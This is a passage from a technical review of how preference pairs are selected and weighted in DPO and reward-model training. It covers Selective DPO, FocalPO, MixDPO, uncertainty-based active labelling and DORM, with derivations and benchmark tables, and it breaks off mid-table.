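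Wrong labels alone don't easily explain this pattern, since the dataset contains the same number of them whatever the model's size. But they may explain part of it. Each model had its own difficulty ranking, and a larger model would probably place the arithmetic pair earlier. The pairs left at the end of its ranking would then be fewer and more often mislabelled. The same pattern would appear if models of every size needed to avoid mislabelled pairs and only the smaller ones needed to avoid pairs like the arithmetic one. The evidence is also limited. It covers three sizes from one model family and one small dataset, and the position of the peak depends on fitting a parabola.

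### Selective DPO

Selective DPO is a training method based on this finding. A developer trains the six scoring models, ranks all the pairs by average validation loss, keeps the easiest portion, and trains on those pairs from easiest to hardest with the standard DPO loss. Gao and colleagues kept the easiest half of UltraFeedback. For a 7B model, the method takes about eight hours of computing on an H100 GPU.

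All figures are win rates in percent. GPT-4 models judged the final results, following the benchmarks' usual procedures. Arena-Hard has 500 difficult prompts. SimPO and WPO are other variants of DPO, and the label-flipping row shows DPO trained after flipping the labels that conflicted with ArmoRM's scores.

| Method | Mistral 7B, AlpacaEval length-controlled | Mistral 7B, AlpacaEval raw | Mistral 7B, Arena-Hard | Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval length-controlled | Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval raw | Llama 3 8B, Arena-Hard |
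|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1 | 12.5 | 10.4 | 18.2 | 15.5 | 15.9 |
| DPO with label flipping | 15.4 | 13.1 | 10.9 | 19.1 | 15.9 | 16.2 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 20.8 | 16.6 | 22.0 | 20.3 | 23.4 |
| WPO | 24.4 | 23.7 | 16.7 | 23.1 | 22.2 | 23.1 |
| Selective DPO | 27.1 | 28.9 | 17.0 | 24.9 | 25.3 | 24.1 |

The gains of 9 to 16 points over DPO advertised by Gao and colleagues are differences in raw win rate. With length control the gains are 12.0 and 6.7 points, and they acknowledge that the method tends to favour longer responses. They also chose the 50% cutoff from the earlier experiment, which used the same AlpacaEval prompts as this test. On Arena-Hard, a more independent check, Selective DPO beat ordinary DPO by 6.6 and 8.2 points but led the best rival by less than one point.

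The DPO baseline may be too low. Gao and colleagues took its scores from the paper that introduced SimPO. In the FocalPO experiments described below, ordinary DPO scored 20.6% with length control, using the same Mistral starting model and also training on UltraFeedback. Against that figure, the gain would be 6.5 points instead of 12.0. The table also doesn't include DPO trained on a random half of the data, so the gain could come from choosing easy pairs or from training on fewer pairs. That control matters because Qi and colleagues, who kept the hardest pairs instead of the easiest, found that a random tenth of the Skywork data also beat the full set.

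Leaving out the hard half of the pairs also lowered mathematics scores. On GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic problems, Mistral 7B scored 40.7% before preference training, 30.4% after DPO and 14.5% after Selective DPO. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised the last score to 28.6%. Gao and colleagues attribute the drop to two things: the method often removes mathematics pairs as too hard, and the trained model often gave the right answer in a conversational form that the test doesn't accept. The other three models also scored lower after Selective DPO than after DPO, by between 0.8 and 6.1 points.

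### Whether the hard pairs are mislabelled

Gao and colleagues concluded that label noise isn't the main reason hard pairs lower performance. They trained Mistral 7B on the Argilla pairs from easy to hard, with the labels of the hardest 40% flipped, and performance dropped as before. If hard pairs were just mislabelled, the noise-robust losses of the previous section would already deal with the problem, and the argument about capacity would be unnecessary.

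The test rules out much less than that, because flipping helps only if more than half of the flipped labels were wrong. The hardest 40% of 7,000 pairs is 2,800. If 30% of those labels are wrong, the original data contain 840 errors in that group, and flipping every label leaves 1,960. Performance would suffer with either the original or the flipped labels, which is the result Gao and colleagues saw. Wang and colleagues did find that flipping helped, but they flipped only the 10% of labels that their models contradicted most strongly.

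The paper also tests two less crude ways of changing labels. Using ArmoRM to decide which UltraFeedback labels to flip raised the length-controlled win rate by only 0.3 points on one model and 0.9 on the other. This is better evidence that label errors aren't the main cause, although it depends on ArmoRM detecting them. Label smoothing raised the win rate by 0.1 points on one model and lowered it by 0.5 on the other. This is weak evidence about errors, because smoothing still leaves the most surprising pairs with the largest gradients.

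Gao and colleagues' examples suggest that pairs are hard for different reasons. They examined three pairs from each of three places in the Mistral ranking of the Argilla data. The three near the 60% mark, where performance begins to decline, had correct labels but needed special skills. One was the addition problem, and another asked for a translation from Japanese to Filipino. They describe the hardest pairs as probably mislabelled, different from the rest of the data, or conceptually complex. In one of these, the prompt asks only for punctuation, but the preferred response adds a long description of Alaska's coastal ferry route.

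In all three of the easiest pairs, the rejected response imitates an excited child, with giggles and bounces written out. In one of the hardest, the preferred response has much the same voice, and the rejected one is a single word. A model that has learned from the rest of the data to penalize this style will assign a low probability to that label, and adding parameters won't help.

Pairs can also be hard because annotators disagree. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer formal answers to casual ones, and a scoring model has learned this frequency. A label for the formal answer has a validation loss of 0.36, and a label for the casual one has a loss of 1.20. If these were the only pairs, removing the hardest half would remove every label for the casual answer. The final model would then be trained on labels that unanimously favor formal answers, even though 30% of annotators prefer casual ones.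 Neither the flipping test nor the model-size test detects this.

Gao and colleagues ruled out two simpler explanations for the drop. To test whether it came from an abrupt change of material as training moved from easy to hard pairs, they mixed random pairs into every batch, but this didn't help. Raising or lowering the learning rate didn't prevent or delay it either.

### How rarely DPO reverses a ranking

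If training can't correct the pairs that a model ranks wrongly, a large gradient on them is wasted at best. Advocates of this view usually cite *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024). The paper measures ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which a language model gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. Most of the published models tested scored below 60% on common preference datasets, even after preference training.

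They then trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on HH-RLHF, using three seeds for each, and followed a sample of 1,000 training pairs. When validation loss was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the model initially ranked in the wrong order. It had mostly widened the margins of pairs that were already in the right order. DPO corrected more of the wrong rankings only long after the model had begun to overfit.

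The DPO loss explains why. Let c be the logarithm of how many times likelier the reference model makes the rejected response than the preferred one. Every pair starts with a predicted probability p = 0.5 and a loss of 0.693. Training has to raise the log ratio of the preferred response to the rejected one by c before the preferred one becomes likelier. At that point the DPO margin is βc, so p = σ(βc), where σ is the logistic function, and the loss is −log σ(βc). The table uses β = 0.1.

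| c | Times likelier the rejected response is at first | p when the ranking switches | Loss at that point | Gradient factor left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.52 | 0.644 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 148 | 0.62 | 0.474 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 490 million | 0.88 | 0.127 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 5 × 10²¹ | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

Large values of c are common because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each token has a log probability of −1 on average, a preferred response that is 50 tokens longer starts with c = 50. The gradient has almost vanished by the time its ranking could switch. Chen and colleagues found that the hard-to-learn pairs were substantially longer than the easy ones, so some of the "misrankings" may reflect only length.

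A pair with c = 50 starts at p = 0.5, just like a pair the reference model ranks correctly, because DPO measures only the change from the reference. These pairs therefore aren't surprising in the sense that matters for weighting. Chen and colleagues distinguish ranking accuracy from reward accuracy, which is whether the implicit reward favours the preferred response. DPO can get the reward right on a pair and leave the ranking wrong, so their experiment doesn't show that large gradients fail to correct surprising pairs.

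A perfect DPO model wouldn't reverse every ranking either. If 70% of annotators prefer a response and β = 0.1, ideal training moves the log ratio by ln(7/3)/0.1, or about 8.5. When c is above 8.5, the rejected response should stay more likely. Chen and colleagues estimated how accurate four published models would be after ideal training, and found that their actual accuracy was 19 to 59 points below the median estimate. But the calculation relies on four votes per pair and treats a unanimous vote as a 99.9% preference. If the true preference were 85%, four annotators would still all choose the preferred response about half the time, so the estimates are probably too high.

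Chen and colleagues' last finding gives some support to leaving out these pairs. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in training, but later ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. They speculate that widening margins too far damages abilities the model acquired in pretraining.

They trained on only one preference dataset and call for tests on others. The toy experiment with three responses shows another way DPO can get an order wrong, but it doesn't repeat their measurement on another dataset.

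### Giving misranked pairs less weight

Developers who don't want to drop hard pairs can give them less weight the harder they are. In *FocalPO*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) reverse focal loss so that it favours pairs the model already ranks correctly. They first considered a weight of (1 − p)^(−γ), but it grows without limit as p approaches 1 and often made training fail numerically. They replaced it with p^γ, giving the loss −p^γ log p, and set γ to 0.05.

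Differentiating this loss with respect to the margin gives a gradient factor of

p^γ (1 − p)(1 + γ ln p).

The result is a bell-shaped curve. With γ = 0.05, it peaks near p = 0.1, at a margin of about −2.2, although Liu and colleagues describe it as highest for pairs with margins near zero. The table compares it with DPO and with the loss −(1 − p) log p, which Liu and colleagues used to favour misranked pairs.

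| p | DPO | FocalPO, weight p^0.05 | Favouring misranked pairs, weight 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.65 | 1.04 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 1.02 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

FocalPO still gives a badly misranked pair 1.4 times the gradient weight of an undecided one, compared with 2.0 times under DPO. Some noise-robust losses cut the weight on such a pair much further, to nearly zero. FocalPO also has only a small effect on calibration. If 70% of annotators prefer a response, the predicted probability settles at 0.72.

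Liu and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback. They also trained an instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B on its own responses, which ArmoRM had labelled. GPT-4 models judged both trained models' answers.

| Method | Mistral 7B, AlpacaEval length-controlled | Mistral 7B, AlpacaEval raw | Mistral 7B, Arena-Hard | Llama 3 8B Instruct, AlpacaEval length-controlled | Llama 3 8B Instruct, AlpacaEval raw | Llama 3 8B Instruct, Arena-Hard |
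|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 20.6 | 18.6 | 16.4 | 48.2 | 47.5 | 33.1 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 21.4 | 17.0 | 53.7 | 47.5 | 33.8 |
| FocalPO | 22.5 | 20.1 | 17.1 | 54.7 | 49.8 | 34.6 |

FocalPO beat DPO on every measure. Its largest gain was 6.5 points, on the length-controlled score for Llama. Its lead over SimPO was at most 2.3 points, and SimPO had the higher raw win rate with Mistral. A one-point difference on AlpacaEval is about eight prompts, and each combination of method and model has only one score.

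It's unclear whether such a small change to the weights could have produced these gains in the way the paper proposes. The Mistral runs used β = 0.01, so a pair would reach p = 0.1 only if training moved the log ratio of its two responses by 220 in the wrong direction. If few pairs moved that far, most stayed in a range where FocalPO's gradient is only slightly smaller than DPO's.

Liu and colleagues also found that favouring misranked pairs did worse than DPO, while favouring correctly ranked pairs did better. This seems to contradict the case for giving surprising pairs extra weight, but the two weightings also differed in strength, with γ = 1 for favouring misranked pairs and γ = 0.05 for favouring correctly ranked ones. As the gradient table shows, the first setting removes four fifths of the push on a pair at p = 0.9, whereas the second changes the push on each pair in the table by at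 most about a third. Favouring misranked pairs may have done worse because the weighting was too strong. A fair test would use the same γ in both directions and try several values.

The paper also misapplies Chen and colleagues' result, which was based on the language model's own probabilities. In its motivation, the paper claims that DPO fails to correct pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly before training, but the implicit reward is zero for every response at that point.

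### Easy pairs first, and another use for the rest

Curriculum learning, which presents easy examples before hard ones, delays the difficult pairs but keeps them. Curriculum-DPO, an early version for preferences, orders pairs by how easy the two responses are to tell apart. *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also accounts for the difficulty of the prompt. Gao and colleagues found that the easiest pairs gave similar results whether shuffled or sorted, so most of the benefit came from leaving out the harder ones.

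Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, did find that DPO worked better with pairs in easy-to-hard order than in random order. They define a hard pair as one whose responses received similar ratings, so their hard pairs are largely different from those with high validation loss. They also controlled for data quantity, a control the Selective DPO table lacks. When they trained Llama 3 8B separately on 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs from each of three difficulty levels, win rates fell as the ratings got closer.

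But they don't recommend discarding the hard pairs. Their method, MixDPO, trains on the easy pairs with DPO and then uses supervised fine-tuning to teach the model the preferred responses from the hard ones. In UltraFeedback, the hard pairs are the 7,387 whose ratings differ by less than 0.5. Adding the fine-tuning stage improved AlpacaEval results, and they report that MixDPO outperformed DPO and several of its variants on three benchmarks.

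Pang and colleagues attribute the difference to likelihood displacement, in which DPO lowers the probability of both responses while widening the gap between them. Displacement is most likely when the two responses are nearly alike, and the lost probability can go to worse text that appears in neither. Supervised fine-tuning avoids the problem because it only raises the probability of the preferred response. On this account, the preferred responses in hard pairs are worth learning from, and the harm comes from training on the comparison.

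Dropping hard pairs has nevertheless spread beyond chat. *Learning More from Less* (2026) trains models to read charts using pairs built from an original chart and an altered copy. It cites evidence that difficult pairs can hurt DPO, so it has GPT-5-mini rate how similar the two charts look and keeps the least similar pairs. This filter removes pairs because the change is hard to see, even though their labels can be accurate.

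Gao, Liu, Pang and their colleagues all tested their methods on language models trained with DPO or a variant of it, not on separate reward models, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation of their principle. A reward model produces scores instead of text, so likelihood displacement can't damage it. It could still learn a false cue from the addition problem and pass the error on to the language model through its scores. But if most of the harm from hard pairs comes from displacement, it should be possible to train a reward model on many pairs that would harm a DPO model of the same size.

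## The case for weighting by uncertainty instead of error

*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) calculates that 100,000 comparisons of summaries, at five minutes each, would take more than four years of full-time work. A language model can generate candidate pairs much faster than people can judge them, so developers have to choose which ones to send to annotators. They can't calculate prediction error without labels, so they can only choose pairs by how surprising each label is likely to be.

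Let p be the probability that the model gives to annotators preferring response A. If the model is right, the label favours A with probability p, at a loss of −log p, and favours B with probability 1 − p, at a loss of −log(1 − p). The expected loss is the entropy of the prediction,

−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p),

which is highest at p = ½. A pair at p = 0.99 can produce a loss of 4.6, but only one time in a hundred, so its expected loss is 0.06. At p = 0.5 either label costs 0.69, so the pairs with the highest expected surprise are ones whose labels can never be very surprising.

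### What one comparison reveals

Fisher information measures how precisely data can fix an unknown quantity, in this case the margin between two responses. It is the average squared slope of the log probability of the label. The slope with respect to the margin is 1 − p if the label favours A and −p if it favours B, so the average is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

After n independent labels on the same pair, the standard error of the estimated margin is about 1/√(n p(1 − p)). The last column of the table shows the number of labels needed to reduce this standard error to 0.5.

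| p | Margin | Information, p(1 − p) | Entropy in bits | Labels for a standard error of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.0099 | 0.08 | 404 |

*Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) compares uninformative preference pairs to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about how good either player is.

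The last column exaggerates the difference if a developer cares only about which response is better. A handful of labels will usually settle that for a pair at 0.99, and knowing whether its margin is 4.1 or 5.1 may not help. A pair at exactly 0.5 has no better response, so no number of labels can identify one.

### Toss-ups and gaps in knowledge

A reward model may be undecided about a pair because it has seen too few similar ones. Statisticians call this uncertainty epistemic, and more data can remove it. They call uncertainty aleatoric when it comes from an even split among annotators, and it remains however much data the model sees.

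Suppose two reward models fit the existing data equally well. For a new pair, one gives response A a 0.1 probability of being preferred and the other gives 0.9. Their average prediction is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit, while each model's prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits. The difference, 0.53 bits, is how much information the label is expected to provide about which model is right. If the label favours A, Bayes' rule raises the second model's probability of being right from 0.5 to 0.9.

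Now suppose both models predict 0.5. The average is still 0.5, with an entropy of 1 bit, but each model's prediction also has an entropy of 1 bit. The difference is zero because either label fits both models equally well. A rule that uses only the average prediction would rank the two pairs as equally worth labelling.

The toss-up still has the maximum Fisher information of 0.25. This measures how quickly labels narrow down the margin but doesn't account for how precisely earlier labels have determined it. If thousands of similar pairs have already fixed the margin at zero, another label adds almost nothing.

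### Rules for choosing pairs

Entropy sampling, often called uncertainty sampling, picks the pairs for which p, the model's predicted preference probability, is closest to one half. It requires the least computation of any rule because it uses only the current model's scores, but it can't distinguish pairs with no clear preference from pairs the model hasn't learned to judge.

Ensemble disagreement means training several reward models and selecting the pairs on which their probabilities vary most. An ensemble of five takes about five times as much training as one model. Monte Carlo dropout is a substitute that requires less training. It runs one model several times with different random parts of the network switched off and treats the results as an ensemble's predictions. Thompson sampling also uses an ensemble, but it picks one member at random and selects the example that member gives the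 highest reward.

Mutual information, which came to 0.53 bits in the example, is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. It often tracks disagreement between models, measured by the variance of their predictions, but not always. Predictions of 0.4 and 0.6 have the same variance as predictions of 0.01 and 0.21, but the mutual information is 0.03 bits for the first pair and 0.09 for the second. In the second pair, a preference for A is 21 times as likely under one model as under the other. Estimating mutual information well requires many plausible models, and producing them takes most of the compute.

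Fisher information designs need only one model. A reward model's last layer multiplies each feature of a response by a learned coefficient and adds up the results. For those coefficients, the information from a set of pairs is the matrix

sum of p(1 − p) d dᵀ,

where d is the difference between the two responses' feature vectors. A D-optimal design picks the set that maximizes the determinant of this matrix, which minimizes the volume of the region where the true coefficients probably lie. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) presents this approach as a principled alternative to heuristics such as entropy sampling.

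The determinant accounts for overlap between pairs. Suppose a model has two features, and two pairs at p = 0.5 both differ by one unit in the first feature only. The matrix has 0.5 and 0 on its diagonal and a determinant of zero, because the pairs provide no information about the second feature. Replacing one of them with a pair that differs by one unit in the second feature raises the determinant to 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. Even if the replacement has p = 0.9, the determinant is 0.25 × 0.09 = 0.0225, so the more predictable pair is still a better choice than a second copy of the uncertain one.

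Searching every possible set of pairs would take too long, so Shen and colleagues give every candidate pair a weight of one and calculate how fast the determinant would fall as they reduced each weight. They keep the pairs with the steepest falls. This method is fast enough to choose pairs while a user waits, but it scores each pair separately, so two identical pairs in an otherwise rare direction will both get high scores.

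The matrix has a row and a column for each feature. Liu and colleagues' statistical survey of RLHF lists 4,096 features for LLaMA 7B, which would give a matrix of about 16.8 million entries. Each pair supplies information in only one direction, so the matrix for any set of fewer than 4,096 pairs would have a determinant of zero. The usual remedies are to add a constant to the diagonal, which represents prior knowledge of the coefficients, or to add the information from pairs that already have labels.

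### Early experiments with ensembles

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) used ensemble disagreement to choose which clips of simulated robots and Atari games people should compare. According to Gleave and Irving, this improved sample efficiency in about three quarters of the tasks, but the results varied widely across tasks. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues found no advantage over random choice in their Atari experiments.

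Gleave and Irving tested active selection by fine-tuning a 417-million-parameter language model on human comparisons of summaries, mostly of Reddit posts. At each step they drew 16 candidate pairs at random from a pool of 92,858 and used a selection rule to pick one to label, up to a total of 4,096. They tried entropy sampling, Thompson sampling and ensemble disagreement with five random seeds. None did significantly better than picking at random.

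They suspect that entropy sampling failed because it favoured pairs with no clear winner. Their accuracy figures fit this explanation. Even after training on the whole pool, the model agreed with only 61.8% of test labels, and its probabilities were reasonably well calibrated. A calibrated model that is right 62% of the time gives its preferred answer an average probability of about 0.62. Most pairs therefore look uncertain, and p does little to identify the ones the model would learn from.

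Ensemble disagreement should avoid this problem, so Gleave and Irving tested whether it tracked actual error. They trained a model on all the human data and treated its probabilities as the truth. They then drew artificial labels from it, trained ensembles on part of the data, and compared each ensemble's disagreement on a pair with its actual error on that pair. The rank correlation rose only from 0.25 with three members to 0.36 with 42, and the best ensemble's disagreement explained about 13% of the variation in error.

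They attribute this to every member starting from the same pretrained language model. Only the randomly initialized final layer and the sample of training pairs differed, so the members tended to make the same mistakes. The robot and Atari models had trained from scratch, so they could diverge more. The experiment covered only one fairly narrow task, and the rules could choose only among existing pairs, so the result doesn't rule out larger benefits elsewhere.

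### Fisher designs and subspace inference

Shen and colleagues report better results with D-optimal designs. They used prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets and, for each training prompt, ten responses from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B or Llama 3 8B. In each round, they drew 500 prompts, which gave 22,500 possible pairs of responses to the same prompt. They then used one of eight selection methods to pick 125 to 1,000 pairs to label. The reward model was a small network that took fixed text embeddings as input, so they could retrain it in minutes after each round.

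The experiments measured how well the reward model ranked 500 responses to each test prompt and how good its top choice was. D-optimal designs, with or without the information from earlier pairs, beat the other methods on both datasets, and their results varied less across the five seeds. The other methods included entropy sampling, a Bayesian mutual information method called BatchBALD, and a design that maximizes the diversity of the features but ignores p. The D-optimal designs also did better with smaller batches, which let the model update its probabilities more often. The paper reports these results as learning curves and doesn't give the number of labels saved.

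The main limitation is that a published reward model supplied all the labels. If the model always picks the response with the higher score, its labels never contain the disagreement that Gleave and Irving blamed for entropy sampling's failure. A reward model can also compare responses to different prompts, which people may find strange or difficult. Shen and colleagues found that allowing these comparisons usually made learning more efficient and helped entropy sampling the most. They also acknowledge that the method depends on informative embeddings, since it can only seek out differences that the embeddings represent.

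*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) focuses on the computing resources needed to produce many plausible models. Tracking the uncertainty of every parameter takes a matrix with one entry for each pair of parameters, or about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries for a model with 7 billion parameters. Its method, PreferenceEKF, lets the parameters vary only along 200 directions, so the matrix has 40,000 entries. An extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking moving objects from noisy measurements, updates the estimate after each label. The method then draws 100 models from the result and uses them to calculate mutual information.

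Zhou and Biyik compared choosing pairs by mutual information with choosing them at random on 12 simulated control tasks, using small networks and five ways of representing uncertainty. Each method started with eight labelled pairs and chose 60 more from a pool of 150,000. The labels came from the true rewards, with some random mistakes. The table shows the difference in the area under the learning curve. This area is larger when a model predicts test labels well after few queries. The p-value is the probability of a gain at least as large as the one shown if choosing by mutual information made no difference.

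| Representation of uncertainty | Active minus random | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | +0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation (a bell curve around one trained network) | +0.04 | 0.011 |
| Sampling the last layer's parameters (MCMC) | +0.03 | below 0.001 |
| PreferenceEKF | +0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |

Active selection helped the ensemble most and raised PreferenceEKF's score by only 0.01. With active selection, PreferenceEKF scored 0.05 above the ensemble, so even with random pairs it must have beaten the actively trained ensemble by about 0.04. In this experiment, the method of learning from each label mattered more than the choice of pairs.

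When Zhou and Biyik replaced mutual information with disagreement or entropy as the selection rule, active selection no longer improved PreferenceEKF or the last-layer sampler, although these remained the two best methods overall. Running time was less of an obstacle. Active selection increased it from 9.9 to 12.1 minutes for PreferenceEKF and from 572 to 780 minutes for the last-layer sampler.

When real people's labels replaced the simulated ones, no method did better with active selection than with random choice. Zhou and Biyik suggest that the crowd workers had different preferences, which a method designed for a single annotator can't represent. Most preference datasets for language models combine the judgments of many annotators, so this result may be more relevant to them than the results with simulated labels. Zhou and Biyik also say it is unclear whether the approach will work for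 reward models as large as modern language models.

### Pairs that already have labels

The information argument is about which labels to buy, so it doesn't automatically apply to a dataset that is already labeled, where the developer no longer needs to estimate how surprising each label will be. Bayes' rule multiplies each model's current probability by the probability it assigns to the observed label, so every pair counts once, as in the ordinary loss.

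A developer can still use p(1 − p) as a training weight. The gradient factor becomes p(1 − p)², where p is now the probability of the recorded label. It peaks at p = ⅓ and falls to 0.019 at p = 0.02, compared with 0.125 at p = 0.5. The factor is half that of the squared error (1 − p)², which is the Hölder-DPO loss at γ = 1. Weighting by uncertainty therefore discounts very surprising examples much as some noise-robust losses do.

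A weight of p(1 − p) preserves calibration, unlike a weight of p or (1 − p)², because it is the same whichever response the label favours. It preserves calibration only if the developer treats the weight as a constant when differentiating.

PreferenceEKF applies a similar discount. The filter scales each update by a factor that shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1, so confident predictions lead to small updates or none, as Zhou and Biyik note. The factor shrinks because the filter uses an approximation that treats labels as equally noisy at every p. The smaller updates protect the model from mistaken labels but also slow the correction of confident errors.

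### DORM

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DORM*, combine uncertainty with a discount for suspicious labels. Their reward model predicts numerical ratings for up to 12 qualities instead of using the Bradley-Terry loss. To set the initial weights, they run the model several times with dropout. They call the variance of the predictions u and define q as

distance between the label and the average prediction / range of the predictions.

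The initial weight is exp(u − γq), where γ is a positive constant. The weight is high when the predictions vary widely and their average is close to the label, and low when the predictions agree with one another but contradict the label.

To check that this separates hard examples from mislabelled ones, Zhang and colleagues picked 1,000 hard pairs with close human ratings and made another 1,000 noisy examples by adding random errors to ratings. The hard pairs averaged 0.23 for u and 0.34 for q, while the noisy examples averaged 0.14 and 0.62. With γ = 1, those averages give a weight of 0.90 for the hard pairs and 0.62 for the noisy examples. The discount for disputed labels (q) accounts for about three quarters of the difference in the exponent, and the bonus for uncertainty (u) accounts for the rest.

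A second stage adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on a separate validation set and penalizes moving them far from their initial values. The table shows the effect of each stage on *RewardBench* scores for a 12-billion-parameter model with 50,000 training examples. To make the comparison fairer, the two versions without the second stage also trained on the validation examples.

| Training method | Average, 3,500 validation examples | Chat Hard, 3,500 validation examples | Average, 10,000 validation examples |
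|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 85.3 | 72.8 | 85.6 |
| Initial weights only | 86.4 | 77.0 | 86.7 |
| Second stage only | 89.1 | 81.3 | 89.4 |
| Both stages | 90.2 | 84.8 | 91.5 |

With the smaller validation set, the initial weights added 1.1 points whether or not the second stage followed. The second stage added 3.8 points, so most of the improvement came from measuring performance on validation data, not from uncertainty. Training was moderately slower with the second stage, at about 3.5 hours per epoch instead of 2.4.

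Zhang and colleagues also compared three ways to measure uncertainty for the initial weights. Dropout scored 86.4, an ensemble 86.1, and a measure based on the sigmoid function 85.2, while the unweighted baseline scored 85.3. The differences are small, but they are consistent with disagreement between models being more useful than how close a single model's prediction is to one half. The researchers didn't report a version with u alone or q alone, so dropout's 1.1-point gain over the baseline could come from emphasizing uncertain examples, discounting disputed ones, or both.

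They also tested a smaller model after randomly flipping some training labels. DORM's lead over unweighted training was 2.7 points with no flips, 3.2 with 5,000 and 3.6 with 10,000. DORM could use 10,000 clean validation examples to set its weights, while the baseline mixed the same examples into its training data, so a small advantage is unsurprising.

The paper's largest limitation is that Zhang and colleagues gave each dataset one weight, to save computation, instead of weighting individual pairs. The experiments therefore varied only the proportions of five datasets. During training, the weight of HelpSteer2 rose from 0.26 to 0.32 and that of OffsetBias fell from 0.16 to 0.06. The results show that choosing the mixture well can improve a reward model, but not that an uncertain pair should count for more than a confident pair from the same dataset.

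The paper interprets low weights as a sign of noisy or less reliable data. But OffsetBias was built to counter common biases in judge models, so its labels should sometimes contradict what a reward model expects. A low weight for OffsetBias could mean that its labels are poor or that the validation set contains few of the cases OffsetBias was meant to fix.

DORM's final model scored 90.5 on *RewardBench*, about the same as a baseline that used 2.4 million examples. Another of the paper's baselines scored 89.9 with only 20,000 examples, so DORM's data efficiency is less unusual than the first comparison suggests.

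### When the model is confidently wrong

Every uncertainty rule relies on the model's own probabilities. Suppose a reward model has learned to favour length and gives the longer response a probability of 0.98 on some pairs, while annotators actually prefer the shorter one 80% of the time. The expected loss on these pairs is 0.10 according to the model's probabilities, but the true average is 0.8 × 3.91 + 0.2 × 0.02, or about 3.13, more than 30 times as high. An entropy rule would rank these pairs near the bottom, although few labels would correct the model more.

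If every member of an ensemble shares the shortcut, disagreement and mutual information are both close to zero. Gleave and Irving found only a weak correlation between disagreement and error, which shows that this can happen in practice. DORM's initial weights would make the problem worse. If the predictions for a response range only from 3.9 to 4.0 and the label is 0, then q is about 40 and the weight is practically zero with γ = 1, even if the label is correct.

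The simplest reply is to choose some pairs at random. Suppose 5% of the candidates are of the problematic kind and a developer buys 1,000 labels, 100 of them for random pairs. About five of those 100 will be problem pairs, and about four of the five will contradict the model. Training on those four should lower the model's confidence on similar pairs until the uncertainty rule begins to select them. Labels on random pairs also give an unbiased estimate of how often the model is wrong. Choosing some pairs at random gives up little in settings like Gleave and Irving's, where active selection had no significant advantage over random selection.

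Selecting for diversity is another remedy. A design that spreads its choices across the feature space will include some problem pairs even if the model is confident about them, provided their features differ from those of other pairs. The D-optimal rule does this only partly, because at p = 0.98 the factor p(1 − p) reduces a pair's information to 8% of what it would be at 0.5. The version that ignores p doesn't discount confident pairs, but it performed worse in the experiments by Shen and colleagues. They also tested a rule that picks the pairs with the widest predicted gaps, which are the confident predictions an entropy rule avoids. This rule also did worse than D-optimal selection, though it could still serve as an occasional audit. Developers who have verified labels can instead look for pairs similar to those the model got wrong, as the Skywork-Reward-V2 team did.

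Better uncertainty estimates would address the cause. Gleave and Irving propose training ensembles from several separately pretrained language models, or using methods that imitate an ensemble of thousands. They point out that the two ways of saving labels conflict, because starting from one pretrained model reduces the number of comparisons needed but makes the ensemble's members too alike for their disagreement to be a good measure of uncertainty. Good average calibration isn't enough, because a model could be right about 98% of the pairs to which it gives a probability of 0.98 and still be wrong four times out of five on one type of pair, if that type made up 2.5% of them and the model was right about all the others.

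## The case for weighting by measured effect on a target

A reward model's prediction error can be equally large on a pair that would improve the model and on one that would make it worse. Uncertainty doesn't distinguish them either, so some researchers measure each pair's effect directly. They choose a set of pairs they trust, called the target or validation set, and weight each training pair by how much it improves the model's performance on that set. A surprising pair can therefore get a high weight, a low weight or zero.

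### Prediction error times agreement

Let g be the gradient of a training pair's margin, the direction in which changing the parameters widens the margin fastest. One step of gradient descent on the pair moves the parameters by η(1 − p)g, where η is the learning rate. Let v be the average of (1 − p)g over the target pairs, which is the direction that lowers the target loss fastest. To a first approximation, the step lowers the target loss by η(1 − p) times the dot product of v and g. Leaving out η gives the pair's influence:

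influence = (1 − p) × (v · g).

Here 1 − p is the prediction error on the training pair, and v · g is the agreement between the pair's gradient and the target's, which is negative when the two gradients point in opposing directions. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives the same product for DPO, where p comes from implicit rewards.

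Suppose a reward model adds 0.2 to a response's score if the answer is correct and 1 for every hundred words. Each target pair has a correct answer and a wrong one of the same length, so every target margin is 0.2, p is 0.55 and the error is 0.45. The table shows the influence of four training pairs.

| Preferred response, compared with the rejected one | p | Prediction error | Agreement | Influence |
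|---|---|---|---|---|
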